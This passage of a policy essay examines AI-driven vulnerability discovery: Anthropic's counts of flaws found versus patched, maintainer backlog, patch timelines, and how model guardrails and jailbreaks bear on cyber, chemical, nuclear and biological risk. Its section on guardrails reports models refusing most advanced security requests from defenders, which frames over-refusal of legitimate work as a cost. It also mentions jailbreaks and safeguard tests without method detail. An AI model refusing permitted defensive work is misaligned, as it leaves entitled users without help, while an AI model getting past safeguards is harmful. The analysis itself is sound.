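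A company can also share what a model finds without sharing the model. Since August, Anthropic has let business customers scan their code with the newer Mythos 5, but only Anthropic and selected partners can use the model directly, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). This gives customers much less opportunity to use the model against someone else's network, though someone who stole a list of unrepaired flaws could still use it.

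### Flaws found and flaws repaired

Early access protects people only if someone fixes the flaws the model finds. The best public figures come from Anthropic (2026), which keeps a running count for open-source software. This is freely shared code, much of it maintained by volunteers, that many other programs depend on.

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
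| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reports without outside review, so some of those may be false alarms. The other 1,862 came from findings that outside firms had reviewed. The firms had confirmed several thousand more but not passed them on. Some of these were duplicates, but Anthropic says a shortage of capacity is holding up many others.

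The backlog is growing. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the same dashboard listed 26,153 findings and 421 patches in early September. In about two months, Claude added 11,813 possible flaws while maintainers patched 208. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic in May to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

Critics doubt that the findings are as valuable as the totals suggest. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, counts only 217 repairs in Anthropic's public ledger. Why the ledger and the dashboard differ so much is unclear. The figure of 217 is probably an undercount, since VulnCheck itself has traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*,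 complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details.

The criticism of quality is stronger. Anthropic advertises that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real, but its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service. They rejected 19 and rated the other six as low severity. Much of the backlog may therefore be unimportant, but somebody still has to read it to find the important reports.

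VulnCheck also notes that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 flaws. That is weak evidence that the danger was exaggerated, because few flaws of any kind are ever known to be exploited. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) puts the year's total at roughly 95,000 catalogued flaws, of which about 200 are on the US government's list of flaws that attackers have used. The list helps administrators decide what to fix first, but it includes a flaw only after someone has used it in an attack.

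Repairs go faster when the owner of the code makes them. Businesses using a scanning tool sold by Anthropic patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Microsoft had issued over 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, compared with about 100 a month in 2025, and it also credits AI for the increase. Progress in open-source software is therefore slow partly because there are too few paid staff, a shortage that money from AI companies or governments could relieve.

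### From a patch to a protected computer

A patch protects a computer only after someone installs it. Microsoft's October release alone fixed more than 1,400 flaws, and administrators had to test and deploy all of the fixes.

By convention, researchers keep a flaw secret for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch. If users then need about 45 days to install the patch, repair takes roughly two months, as long as the shorter adaptation buffer in the earlier worked example. A flaw reported on the first day would be repaired just in time, but a month's wait for review would make the repair too late. The two-month estimate is also optimistic, because the two-week average presumably leaves out the many flaws that nobody had yet patched.

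The weeks after a patch appears are becoming more dangerous, since attackers can study the patch to find the flaw it fixes. Google has found at least one criminal or espionage operation that turns new patches into working attacks without a human, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). Faster patching doesn't protect against flaws that only attackers know of. A suspected Chinese espionage group used a flaw in VMware's server-management software for more than two months before a fix existed, according to the same roundup.

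Some software maintainers are changing how they release fixes. The team behind OpenSSH, a tool for logging in to remote computers, has seen researchers independently rediscover bugs that AI tools had already found. It now plans to release fixes more often instead of saving them up. If honest researchers keep finding the same bugs, attackers with similar tools probably will too. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, lets some customers install AI-written patches before its engineers have finished checking them. That saves time but risks breaking something, which a hospital may fear more than a possible attack.

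### What guardrails cost defenders

Guardrails can obstruct defenders, as happened when Hugging Face tried to investigate a break-in it had suffered. OpenAI's tests suggest how common such refusals could be. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of requests for advanced security work, such as developing chains of exploits. The version for a broad group of approved defenders answered 2%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI reserves for a smaller group, answered 95%.

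A defender outside that smaller group therefore gets almost no help with these tasks. The overall effect on defence is harder to judge, because much of the work is finding and repairing ordinary flaws, and requests for help with that may be less restricted. Anthropic says generally available models can already find large numbers of these flaws. Looser guardrails would do little for a maintainer who already receives more reports than they have time to handle.

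They could, however, help with checking reports, one of the slowest stages. A working exploit is good evidence that a flaw is real and serious, and a maintainer might dismiss a false alarm sooner if a model tried to exploit the reported flaw and failed. The same exploit would also be useful to an attacker, so this is a better argument for approving more defenders quickly than for removing the guardrails from everyone's model.

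### Which response suits which danger

For nuclear weapons, the best response is to keep guarding the nuclear material and to test whether AI makes the sites that hold it easier to attack. Stricter filters on questions about nuclear physics would add little.

Binding rules on safeguards would probably help most against chemical weapons. Controls on ingredients have gaps that governments can't close without burdening ordinary industry, and in FAR.AI's tests some leading models had far weaker safeguards on this subject than others. The case for withholding a model is weaker than in biology, because a chemical doesn't spread from person to person and a single attack is unlikely to kill as many people as a pandemic.

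The biological risk justifies both compulsory DNA screening and strict safeguards on the models. Screening misses natural pathogens and some suppliers, so it isn't enough on its own. If testers found a jailbreak that gave substantial new help with a pandemic pathogen, and the developer couldn't fix it quickly, withholding the model would be reasonable.

In cybersecurity, the strongest policy is to combine layered safeguards with early access for defenders and much more money for repairs. A short delay before public release makes sense if defenders use the time.

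Jailbreaks in biology and cybersecurity call for different responses, partly because dangerous biological information stays useful for longer. A correct method for making a pathogen stays correct, and a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software patch. A developer should therefore close a serious biology jailbreak at once, even if the fix blocks some honest researchers for a while. A method for exploiting a software flaw stops working on each computer once it is patched. After a cyber jailbreak, the developer can search its records for the flaws the user found, report them to the maintainers and warn the likely targets. It should also try to keep the model available to defenders, who lost access along with everyone else when the government suspended Fable 5.

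This approach depends on repairs that are still too slow. An attacker can empty a database in an afternoon, and some old equipment will never get a patch. Until maintainers can fix vulnerabilities as fast as the models find them, developers have good reason to keep blocking exploit-writing on their public models, even though a skilled attacker will sometimes get past the block.
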